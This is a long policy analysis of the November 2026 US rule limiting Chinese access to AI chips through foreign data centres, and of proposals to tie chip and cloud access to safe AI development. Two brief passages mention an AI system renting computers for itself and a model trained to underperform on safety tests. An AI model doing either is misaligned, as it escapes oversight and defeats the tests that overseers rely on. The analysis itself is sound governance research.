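Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, and American authorities are investigating whether it also diverted chips to China. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the new rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

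Smuggling and rental call for different checks. An inspector who counts the chips in a Malaysian data centre can find out whether any are missing, but not who is using them remotely from Beijing.

### A broader rule that nobody enforced

The Biden administration tried to control both in January 2025 with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions and limits that depended on the country. Eighteen close allies got the easiest terms.

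Data-centre operators could also apply to BIS for approval as "validated end users". Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes two kinds of approval. Universal approval let an operator build in many countries but limited how much of its computing power it could place in each region. National approval capped the number of chips an operator could have in a given country. Both carried conditions on security and on who could have access.

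Some conditions concerned the AI models themselves. The rule controlled the *weights* of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone copying the model would need them. An approved operator could keep such weights only in certain allied countries, or in facilities elsewhere that companies from those countries owned or ran, according to the regulations as CustomsMobile reproduces them. These conditions mainly addressed theft and location, but they came closer to regulating how companies handle AI than the 2026 rule does.

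Companies were supposed to comply from 15 May 2025. Two days before that, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. According to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), the administration said the rule stifled innovation, was too complex and harmed diplomatic relations.

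In guidance issued the same day, BIS warned companies against using Huawei's AI chips and listed signs that a buyer might be diverting American ones. It also told chip sellers that a cloud provider's plan to train AI models for Chinese companies was a warning sign of possible use for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained models that could support such uses risked being put on the Entity List, the American trade blacklist. Ordinary commercial rental of chips still appeared to be lawful.

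The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. This removed the control on model weights and the approval scheme for data centres, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### How section 744.24 works

The main new provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, covers advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. A company needs a licence to send these to a foreign data centre if it knows the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to covered companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in any of 22 embargoed countries, which include China, Russia and Iran. The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group is therefore covered.

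TPP stands for total processing performance and measures how much arithmetic a chip can do:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, at peak) × (number of bits in the operation)

The formula multiplies by 2 because each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989.5 trillion such steps a second with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. With 16-bit numbers it does half as many steps, so its TPP is the same. If the formula didn't multiply by the number of bits, a chip could score higher just by using less precise numbers.

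Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips. The threshold is 12,000,000 and one H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre can rent covered companies at most 757 H100s without reaching it. National Law Review calculates that fewer of the newer chips are needed to reach the threshold.

| Nvidia hardware | TPP of each | Number needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
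| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The threshold is low compared with the largest AI data centres, which have tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice as much, 26.9 million TPP a year, without a licence. But 757 H100s could still train a model like DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek said that training V3 in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 made for China with the same TPP. At that rate, 757 chips would need about five months, not counting earlier experiments.

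The threshold depends on how much capacity covered companies can use, not on the size of the data centre. A site with 20,000 H100s that rents 700 of them to Chinese companies is below the threshold, while a site with 1,000 that rents them 800 is above it. Once a site is above the threshold, a seller needs a licence to send it any covered chips, apparently even those meant for other customers. This works like a joint threat, since renting too much capacity to Chinese companies puts the supply for all other customers at risk.

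BIS also adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". A digital link is enough. Suppose an operator rents 300 H100s in Malaysia, 300 in Thailand and 200 in Brazil to covered companies. Each site is well below the threshold on its own, but if the sites are linked, their total of 12.7 million TPP puts the operator over it.

A Chinese developer might therefore rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators. Training one large model this way would be awkward, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, and connecting them could make the data centres count as linked. Running a finished model for many users would be much easier, since each site could answer its own share of the requests.

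Section 744.24 covers indirect as well as direct access, so a data centre can't get around it by renting to a Singaporean reseller that serves Chinese companies. A licence may also be needed when a customer from a permitted country uses the capacity to train or supply models for covered companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

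### What the seller has to find out

If a rule applies only to sellers who know a certain fact, they have a reason not to ask about it. American export law partly addresses this by treating sellers as knowing a fact if they are aware that it is highly probable. Under section 744.24, sellers are also expected to collect information on how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers.

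If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS treats this as a "red flag" and presumes that the seller knows of the forbidden use. The seller must either resolve the doubt before shipping or get a licence. The presumption raises p, the chance of punishment in the supplier's condition, because the government no longer has to prove what the seller knew.

The presumption will probably catch some honest data centres, such as those that have promised their customers confidentiality or keep poor records. But finding out who owns a customer is usually easier than finding out what the customer is doing, which Microsoft found difficult with Israel's defence ministry.

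If no licence is needed at delivery, the seller must tell the buyer that one will be needed if the buyer later exceeds the threshold. BIS counts such a change of use as a new transfer, even if the chips stay where they are. The data centre's operator must then get the licence, whether or not it imported the chips. American companies that run data centres abroad must also comply.

None of the usual licensing exceptions apply, but BIS decides applications case by case, so it can still approve lawful rentals that pose little risk. However, case-by-case review also leaves an operator unsure what it would have to do to get a licence, so the rules give it only weak assurance.

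The only exemption is for data centres that serve covered companies solely by running "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social networks use to choose which products or videos to show people. The system must only rank, filter or suggest, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. A Chinese retailer could rent thousands of H100s abroad to rank products for shoppers, but not to run a chatbot for them. Because the same chips can do both jobs, applying this exemption does require someone to know what the customer is running.

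Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't define "significant" for this purpose, though BIS seems to have the 12 million threshold in mind.

### A new reading of the 2023 rule

BIS also announced that its 2023 rule had always covered some rentals. It interprets a chip as being "for" a Chinese company if that company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's total computing power. This test depends on the company's share, so it can apply to a site too small for section 744.24.

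| H100s in the data centre | Rented to one Chinese company | 2023 rule | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 400 | Applies (67 percent) | Doesn't apply (6.3 million TPP) |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | Doesn't apply (10 percent) | Applies (15.8 million TPP) |

BIS wants companies that broke the 2023 rule under this reading to report themselves. National Law Review mocks the reading as the discovery of a ban that nobody had noticed. Companies had some reason to think the rentals were lawful, because BIS had earlier advised that cloud services fell outside its rules. Reinterpreting rules this way also makes a government's next assurance less believable, because a data centre that complies today can't be sure that the same conduct will still comply in three years.

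### Five countries and their governments

The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. BIS considers the risk of diversion from these countries higher than normal and may add others. Companies headquartered in the United States don't need this licence if the seller sends BIS monthly reports.

Amazon could therefore bring chips into a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor could. BIS may well find an American company easier to supervise. But a local operator could reasonably suspect that the rule is partly meant to help American companies gain market share, just as foreign suppliers may when a coercer treats its own firms more leniently.

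The Commerce Department also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and might respond with import restrictions and additions to the Entity List, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This means the United States is also pressing host governments to police their data centres, much as Israel pressed its neighbours to police armed groups. Import restrictions could hurt companies that have nothing to do with chips, such as furniture makers, and give them a reason to complain to their own government.

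Malaysia and Singapore are far more capable hosts than Lebanon was in the 1990s. Both were already investigating whether servers that passed through Malaysia had gone on to forbidden destinations. The week before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. That can't have been a response to the published threat, though Malaysia may have expected it. Power records could help detect missing chips, because a data centre that has sent half of its chips to China should use less electricity, but they wouldn't show who rents the remaining chips.

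### Headquarters, not safety

Under the rule, which is a form of conditional supply, a data centre operator can keep buying American chips if it limits its business with covered companies and has any other licence it needs. As with banks under secondary sanctions, an operator that earns little from Chinese customers will probably drop them. One that depends on a single Chinese tenant might refuse and keep using the chips it already has.

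For a Chinese AI developer, the rule is closer to plain denial. The licence requirement depends on where the developer or its parent has its headquarters, not on how it trains or tests its models. Above the threshold, a data centre needs a licence to serve a Chinese developer however carefully that developer works, but wouldn't need one for a Canadian developer with worse safety practices. BIS might attach safety conditions to individual licences, but the rule doesn't require any. The rule may slow dangerous work in China by slowing AI work there generally, without giving anyone a reason to work more safely.

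BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions on American technology. Safe development was never the government's stated aim. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced a bill on the same subject, told Congress that controls on physical exports let China "access our tech through the cloud", as Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. If the United States, for military reasons, won't let a Chinese company buy a chip, it's hard to see why the company should be free to use the same chip remotely.

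Renting out chips gives more leverage over a customer than selling them, because a data centre can cut off a renter at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip that is already in China. Forbidding rental gives up that leverage. The leverage is limited, though, because a developer that has finished training a model can download it and leave.

BIS has also become more willing to allow some sales to China itself. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* made it possible to sell Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, on conditions that include checks against unauthorised remote access. A Chinese company might now find it easier to get permission to buy a chip than to rent many of them in Malaysia, which doesn't fit well with the argument for consistency.

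Section 744.24 also does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have never left the country. Some Chinese companies might therefore move their rentals to Virginia or Texas. American officials could supervise those data centres more easily, but China would still have access to American computing power.

### Whether BIS can regulate a service

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports and transfers of *items*, meaning goods, software and technology. A Thai company that rents out time on its chips sends none of these to the renter. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took this view in its earlier advice on cloud computing.

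BIS had also supported Lawler's bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the 2018 law to remote use. Li (2026) reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House passed it by a large majority in January 2026. It has not become law. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new statute, and doubts whether the existing one supports every part of the rule.

The government has a good answer for new sales, because the licence covers the chip's export and the government has long refused exports because of how the buyer would use the goods. Its answer is weaker for chips that are already installed. When a data centre in Thailand takes on a Chinese customer, the chips stay in the same racks under the same owner, so calling this a "transfer" stretches the word. The 90-day requirement is even odder, because the rule doesn't specify which prohibition the licence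 would exempt a data centre from.

Courts are unlikely to rule on this soon. The 2018 law exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge a regulation, so the question may not reach a court until the government tries to punish someone. The rule could change conduct well before then, because a foreign operator that doubts BIS's authority still has to buy its next chips from sellers that would rather not test that authority. Military contractors similarly began reviewing their use of Claude before any court had considered Hegseth's order.

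### Who will enforce it

BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes that wording as a sign of disagreement within the government. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

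This matters because BIS has to judge the licence applications and investigate violations. The presumption of knowledge makes a case easier to prove, but BIS still has to bring it. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had already faced criticism because his department hadn't put Megaspeed on the Entity List. If chip sellers conclude that BIS never wanted the rule, they may expect it to enforce the rule loosely.

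Companies were still working out their obligations in early December. A seller may now have to learn about its customer's customers, and sometimes about who receives the models those customers train. The rule also makes it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for designers that lack American approval. Holland & Knight warned on 1 December that designers in some friendly countries, including Israel, would face immediate disruption unless they already had that approval.

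BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the threshold or define "significant". Data centres with large Chinese customers have until 17 February to get a licence, so they may have to apply before they know whether BIS will revise the rule.

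## Proposals to make chips and cloud access depend on safe conduct

The November 2026 rule depends on where a data centre's customers have their headquarters. Since 2023, several researchers and one prominent AI executive have proposed conditions that would depend on how those customers develop AI. Wherever it was based, a company would keep its computing power if it tested its models and let inspectors in, and lose it if it refused.

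### A condition on buying Nvidia chips

In an interview published in September 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind who was then running the start-up Inflection AI, called Nvidia's chips "an incredibly practical chokepoint" for imposing American rules on the rest of the industry (Gordon, *U.S. should use Nvidia's powerful chips as a 'chokepoint'*, 2023). He wanted the United States to require every buyer of the chips to promise at least as much as seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Inflection, had recently promised voluntarily at the White House. Those companies had agreed to test models before release, invest in cybersecurity and develop ways to identify AI-generated content.

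The American government would set the condition, Nvidia would withhold chips from buyers that refused to sign, and those buyers could presumably get them by signing later. As Gordon reports it, the proposal left open who would check that buyers kept their promises. Without a check, the condition would do little, because a developer could sign and then change nothing. The condition would have placed no new burden on Inflection, which had already signed.

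Nvidia might have given in more easily than most suppliers. In 2023 it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand, so it would have lost little by refusing one buyer and selling to another. But its forgone profit (R in the supplier's condition) would have been much larger if a whole market had rejected the terms. Up to a quarter of its data-centre revenue came from China, where companies might well have refused to make promises drafted in Washington. Suleyman rated the chances of American legislation as "very low".

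### Know-your-customer rules for computing power

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that companies renting out AI chips be required to check who their customers are, as banks are. The American government would set a threshold, measured in total computing operations, that only developers of the most advanced models would reach. For customers above it, a provider would have to verify their identity, watch for fraud, keep records, and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile drawn up by the government. The government could then tell the provider to refuse that customer.

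Providers already charge by the chip-hour, so they could use their billing records to estimate how many operations each customer runs. The government would have to revise the threshold as developers learned to train models more efficiently. Providers would also have to confirm that each customer was a real legal entity. Egan and Heim note that this check could help stop an AI system from renting computers for itself.

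The scheme by itself requires customers to identify themselves, not to act safely. A customer refused for hiding its identity could presumably get access by revealing it, while one considered dangerous would get access only if the government changed its mind. Egan and Heim saw the scheme as groundwork for later safety rules, which officials can hardly enforce if they don't know who is training the largest models.

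They also advised against banning Chinese customers from the cloud altogether. A ban would give up the leverage that renting provides, take business from American companies and push China towards its own chips. The 2026 rule is closer to the ban than to the monitored access they recommended.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, went further and gave compute providers four roles:

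- **Securing:** protecting models and data from theft.
- **Keeping records:** retaining information on who used how much computing power.
- **Verifying:** checking customers' identities and whether their work matches what they declared.
- **Enforcing:** limiting or ending access for customers that break the rules.

Suppose a law requires a developer to notify the government before it trains a very large model. The developer asks a provider for 20,000 chips, and the provider withholds them until it sees proof of the notification. During training, the provider compares the developer's use with its declaration. If they don't match, the provider reports the difference and can stop that job, reduce the number of chips or close the account. The developer can regain access by taking the step it missed.

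Under this arrangement, the provider only has to check a certificate and a quantity. A regulator decides whether the training is safe, which is the most difficult judgement, because it has better access than the provider. Microsoft, for example, couldn't easily tell what an Israeli intelligence unit was storing on its servers.

Several of the largest developers own their data centres and have no outside provider that could refuse them service. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that use their own chips, so that Meta, for instance, couldn't avoid them by calling its use internal. But a company is unlikely to cut off its own laboratory, so a regulator would have to inspect the company directly or put pressure on its chip suppliers.

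### What a provider's records reveal

Heim and colleagues interviewed six compute providers and studied the privacy policies of others to find out what they already collect.

| Information | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses and payment details | Who is renting, if the details are genuine | Who ultimately controls the customer |
| Number of chips and hours rented | The most computing the customer could have done | How many models it trained, and for what |
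| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the work resembles training or everyday use of a model | What the model is learning |
| Code and data | What data the model learned from and which tests the developer ran | Little, but providers normally can't see it |

The second row allows a simple calculation:

most operations possible = chips × seconds rented × peak operations per second

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. A customer that rents 10,000 of them for 90 days can therefore perform at most 0.77 × 10²⁶ operations, so the provider can tell from the bill alone that the customer didn't use them to train a reportable model.

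If the customer rents 20,000 chips, the most it could have done is 1.54 × 10²⁶ operations, and the bill is no longer conclusive because chips rarely run at full speed. At 40 percent of full speed, the customer would have done only about 0.6 × 10²⁶ operations, perhaps divided among several models. Billing data is therefore more useful for ruling out violations than for proving them.

Power use and network traffic can help show what kind of job a customer is running. Training a very large model keeps thousands of chips steadily busy and exchanging results in regular patterns, with little traffic to the outside world. Heim and colleagues cite a test in which software sorted AI jobs among ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy, using data from more than 3,000 jobs. They warn that real customers' jobs would be harder to classify, because the researchers who build such classifiers mostly ran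 the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware. Even a 5 percent error rate would wrongly flag 50 of every 1,000 lawful jobs. Heim and colleagues suggest asking the customer for an explanation before reporting a flagged job to anyone.

A provider with all of this data still couldn't tell whether a model could help someone make a weapon, or whether the developer had tested for that. Two training runs of the same size on the same chips can look similar from outside, even if one developer is careful and the other is reckless. Cloud providers can therefore enforce a condition about training size much more easily than one about safety. Governments use size as a substitute because larger models tend to be more capable.

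Each provider also sees only its own customers, so someone would have to combine the providers' records to learn how much computing power a developer used in total. Egan and Heim asked the government to explain what providers may share with each other without breaking competition law.

### Certifying countries

American rules on cloud companies don't reach a developer that uses a foreign company's data centre, so other proposals apply the condition to whole countries. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues suggested an international organisation that would certify states whose regulation of AI met agreed standards. Until a state was certified, other states could refuse to sell it specialised chips or to import goods from it that depended on AI. Trager and colleagues call this *jurisdictional certification*, and they borrowed parts of it from the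 way governments oversee civil aviation and shipping.

The organisation would have to inspect only a few dozen regulators, but a careful developer in a badly regulated country would lose its chips along with everyone else there. It could lobby its government or move abroad, but it couldn't keep its supply by behaving well. A government with a weak regulator might also want to comply but be unable to, as some states were when other governments told them to control armed groups.

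Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed conditions on both companies and states. Domestically, a government would let a company gather large numbers of advanced chips only if the company accepted oversight. At first, the company would have to give notice of large training runs. Later, it would have to submit risk assessments before starting them. Eventually, it might need regulators' approval both to train a model and to release it.

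An International AI Agency would set standards and monitor compliance, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. Under a separate "Secure Chips Agreement", members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to states that the agency hadn't found compliant. Members could reassess a state once it complied. Belfield calls this arrangement a "carrot-and-stick". It resembles the nuclear suppliers' condition that buyers accept inspection.

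Belfield argues that chips are better suited than nuclear equipment to a rule that makes supply depend on safe conduct. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The most advanced AI chips are about 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so the rule would not affect most of the electronics trade. Chips are also hard to stockpile because a newer generation outperforms them within a few years.

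Inspectors wouldn't have to count every chip. If 2,000 of a data centre's 100,000 chips were missing, a check for 150 chips chosen at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.98^150). Such a check would show whether the chips are in place, but not how the developer uses them.

China is the main difficulty. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely than one that includes it, because of the rivalry between the US and China, China's objections to the chip controls, and fears of espionage. He also says the agreement would be better for China than existing controls, because China could regain access if others can verify its assurances. That is true only if China could actually qualify. If the members never intend to certify it, the agreement is in effect an embargo on China. By contrast, the Soviet Union attended the nuclear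 suppliers' first meetings, so their rules didn't look like one bloc's rules for the other.

### Offering wider access to governed chips

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, starts with countries that can't train advanced models. These countries can use AI without depending on a foreign company by running *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. But anyone can also alter these models, and removing their safeguards takes little computing power. Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models would push users towards less visible suppliers, and that governments should control the hardware instead.

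In his "safety-conditioned export framework", chip makers would build tamper-resistant monitoring into their products in exchange for permission to sell them more widely. The first rules would be light. The hardware would log very large training runs, tie the most capable models to registered machines so they couldn't be copied freely, and report at regular intervals. A chip that missed a report would lose some capability but wouldn't shut down at once.

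Regional authorities, perhaps under the African Union, the South-East Asian bloc ASEAN or the South American bloc Mercosur, would check these reports and settle disputes. A user that broke the rules would first have to correct the problem under closer monitoring. If the problem persisted, the user would lose its certification, and in serious cases an international body could ask member states to stop selling it chips.

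Chip makers have more reason to welcome this than an ordinary restriction, because complying would bring them customers. In the supplier's condition, the wider market acts as a reward (C). Buyers may also trust a regional authority more than an American one to recognise that they have complied. But the exporting states would have to trust it too, and they might not if it were lenient towards its own members.

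Gomes begins with the problem that people can now run and modify small open-weight models on ordinary computers. The framework doesn't quite fit this problem, because monitoring in data-centre chips would miss most of that activity. Such monitoring would work better on large training runs and on the most capable models, which need many advanced chips.

### Chips that need a renewed licence

Sellers normally lose their leverage over a chip once they deliver it. *Hardware-enabled mechanisms* would let sellers or governments keep some of that leverage. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses several kinds.

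One mechanism is *attestation*, in which a chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign statements about itself, such as which software it is running or how many operations it has performed. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a statement came from that chip.

*Location verification* can use the speed of light to limit how far away a chip could be. A trusted computer sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the computer. If the computer is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip cannot be in China. But a slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, because ordinary network delays can also cause one. A government that treated every slow reply as evidence of smuggling would accuse many honest owners.

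*Offline licensing* would change the bargaining more than any other mechanism. The chip would perform certain work only while it held a signed, unexpired licence, which it could check by itself without a constant internet connection. An owner that stopped meeting the conditions would not get another licence until it met them again.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that combines these functions. A second processor would sit beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure and monitor everything going in and out. It could confirm that a model took less than a certain amount of computing to train without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. It could also stop working unless it received an update at regular intervals, such as every three months. The owner alone might set its rules, or a group of states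 might have to agree on them.

Requiring developers to renew licences for the chips they already have would add leverage to a refusal to sell them new ones. Suppose a developer's computing power doubles every year because it keeps buying chips. If sellers refuse it new ones, after three months it still has 84 percent of the power it would otherwise have had, and after a year it has half. If its existing chips need a new licence every three months, it can lose the use of all of them within that time.

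The power to disable chips already in use makes it more important to assure developers that their chips will keep working if they comply. A developer that could lose only future purchases can survive an unreasonable demand, but one whose chips could all stop working may not, so it has more reason to look for chips that don't need licences before any dispute begins. The licensing authority could reduce this fear by publishing its conditions and renewing licences automatically unless it found a violation.

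None of the designs was ready for this use when these researchers described them. O'Gara and colleagues list resistance to physical tampering, especially by states, as an unsolved problem, along with privacy, cost and the time needed to get new features into mass production. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but say that early versions may have to be less secure and use simpler rules. Automated checks can also verify how much computing took place more easily than whether the resulting model is safe. Petrie and colleagues say that designing tests that a developer couldn't train its model to underperform on is a very difficult open problem.

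The mechanism would also not cover chips already in use. Gomes replies that governments phased out leaded petrol and ozone-destroying chemicals gradually, and that the ungoverned share of computing power would shrink as new chips arrived. If total computing power doubled every year and every new chip had the mechanism, the older chips would make up only an eighth of the total after three years. But they could still train any model they can train today, so the mechanism would do more to limit the next generation of models than to prevent people from reproducing the current one.

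### Who could switch the chips off

Whoever controls the licences could use them for other purposes. Gomes cites warnings that governments might shut down legitimate research, favour certain companies or deny computing power to political opponents. Existing controls have served purposes other than security. In August 2025 the United States let Nvidia and AMD sell some less advanced chips to China in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government can threaten a company's suppliers over the terms of a contract.

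Gomes suggests requiring several authorities to sign before anyone can restrict a chip, as some nuclear weapons require more than one person to authorise their use. He would also keep public logs of every decision, make the rules expire unless governments renew them, and give civil-society groups seats in the oversight body.

Requiring more signatures protects users but also makes enforcement harder. Suppose there are five authorities. Each would agree to a politically motivated cut-off 30 percent of the time and to a justified one 90 percent of the time, and they decide independently. (These figures are invented.)

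| Signatures needed | Chance of a political cut-off | Chance of a justified cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 92% |
| All 5 | 0.2% | 59% |

Four signatures look like a good compromise here, but real governments wouldn't decide independently. Close allies might approve each other's political requests, and rivals might block each other's justified requests, as China and Russia did when they vetoed further limits on North Korea's oil imports.

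Conditions on supply also raise a concern about sovereignty, because they would let a few governments set rules for everyone else. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15 percent, and that only 30 countries host public cloud centres with the necessary chips. Belfield expects the complaint often made about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it divides the world into states that are allowed a dangerous capability and states that are not. He thinks large chip buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent such a division.

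His reply, that the United States restricts chips anyway, is reasonable but incomplete. A country that can earn access by meeting a published standard is better off than one that depends on case-by-case decisions in Washington. It would be better off still if it helped write the standard, which is the main attraction of the regional bodies Gomes suggests.

Privacy seems a smaller problem for the cloud proposals than for the hardware ones. Heim and colleagues would monitor only a few companies with enormous orders, mostly using data that providers already collect for billing. Privacy laws such as the European Union's protect individuals much more than companies. Still, detailed records of how a company uses its chips can reveal trade secrets. A processor that monitors all data going in and out of a chip would need strong protection, even if it reported only yes or no.

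Conditions could also speed up the development of rival chips, as Egan and Heim feared a ban on cloud access would. Belfield answered in 2024 that existing export controls already gave China this incentive, and that China was still years if not decades from an independent supply. This answer is stronger for China than for other countries. Gomes also cites Heim's warning that even American allies might avoid chips that someone else could switch off, in which case a mechanism meant to allow wider sales could reduce them.

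### What governments had adopted by December 2026

The American government took up parts of the early cloud proposals and then dropped some of them. Besides the reporting rule for large models, Executive Order 14110 called for American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in early 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The November 2026 rule requires chip sellers to ask how foreign data centres check their customers, which revives some of the identity checks for a different purpose.

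In early December 2026, three more measures were close to passing as part of the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. The Match Act would tighten controls on the machines that make chips. The Chip Security Act would require some way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad or keep an inventory of them.

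The last of these is the closest to the hardware proposals, but it leaves a lot open. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March version that gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and accepts software, hardware or periodic inspections. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections needn't come at short notice, unlike some nuclear inspections. The quoted text calls for a way to detect whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, which is a much weaker control than a licence that can stop the chip working.

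The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, as Newsroom America reported in *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He added that they never put it in writing.

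Nvidia then imposed a condition of its own. On 30 November it announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports that the software can track where processors are for American government audits. Three days after the announcement, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the company's compliance with export controls. Nvidia was making supply conditional while under pressure from its own government, and the requirement suggests that at least basic location tracking was practical by then.

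All of these American measures depend on where chips are or who uses them, and none makes supply depend on how a developer tests its models or protects them from theft. The European Union's AI Act regulates the development of advanced models and presumes that those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations need stricter rules, but it enforces the rules on developers directly instead of through their chip suppliers.

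Belfield's plan begins with much the same tools as the Chip Security Act. Governments would register chips, then audit them, then build location checks and other controls into the hardware. After that, they would refuse to sell chips to countries without safety rules. The United States is working on the early steps, but its aim is to keep chips away from China, and it could complete those steps without making sales conditional on safety.

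## Where AI computing differs from a resource that can be withheld

Every proposal to make chips or cloud access conditional assumes that a developer would rather change how it works than lose its computing power. Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, tried to explain when organisations give in like this, using case studies of Israeli managers and American defence contractors under government pressure. Their theory, known as resource dependence, applies Emerson's account of power to whole organisations. They proposed that an organisation will comply with an outside demand if:

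1. It knows about the demand.
2. It gets resources from whoever makes the demand.
3. Those resources are important to its work.
4. The other party controls them, and the organisation can't get them elsewhere.
5. The organisation doesn't control anything the other party needs to survive.
6. The other party can see what the organisation does and judge whether it has complied.
7. Complying doesn't conflict with the demands of others it depends on.
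8. The organisation doesn't control what the demand says.
9. It is able to do what the demand requires.
10. It wants to survive.

The second condition needs adjusting for indirect coercion. The American government doesn't sell chips, so a developer has to believe that Nvidia or a cloud company will act on the government's demand. A developer that helps write the demand can also make it easy for itself to meet. Mustafa Suleyman, for example, wanted every buyer of Nvidia's chips to make promises that his own company had already made.

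Conflicting demands are a particular problem for Chinese developers. A developer that had only its suppliers to please might agree to foreign inspections in return for chips. But Tan (2026) reports in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that Beijing has required Chinese technology companies to use more Chinese chips. In *More than a Metaphor*, Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013) consider such competing pressures the theory's most distinctive insight, which researchers have widely neglected.

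The ten conditions are better used as a checklist than as a law. Wry and colleagues examined every article citing the book in 29 leading journals between 1978 and 2011, and found that most cited it only as a formality. Research that used the theory seriously has largely supported it, but much of that work examines how companies escape dependence, such as through mergers and alliances, rather than whether they obey demands. Davis and Cobb (2009) add in *Resource Dependence Theory* that the early tests compared whole industries, which can mislead because a pattern across groups may not hold for their members. For example, well over 90 percent of Black voters chose Barack Obama in the 2008 American presidential election, yet his share of the vote was, if anything, slightly lower in states with larger Black populations.

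### Power imbalance and mutual dependence

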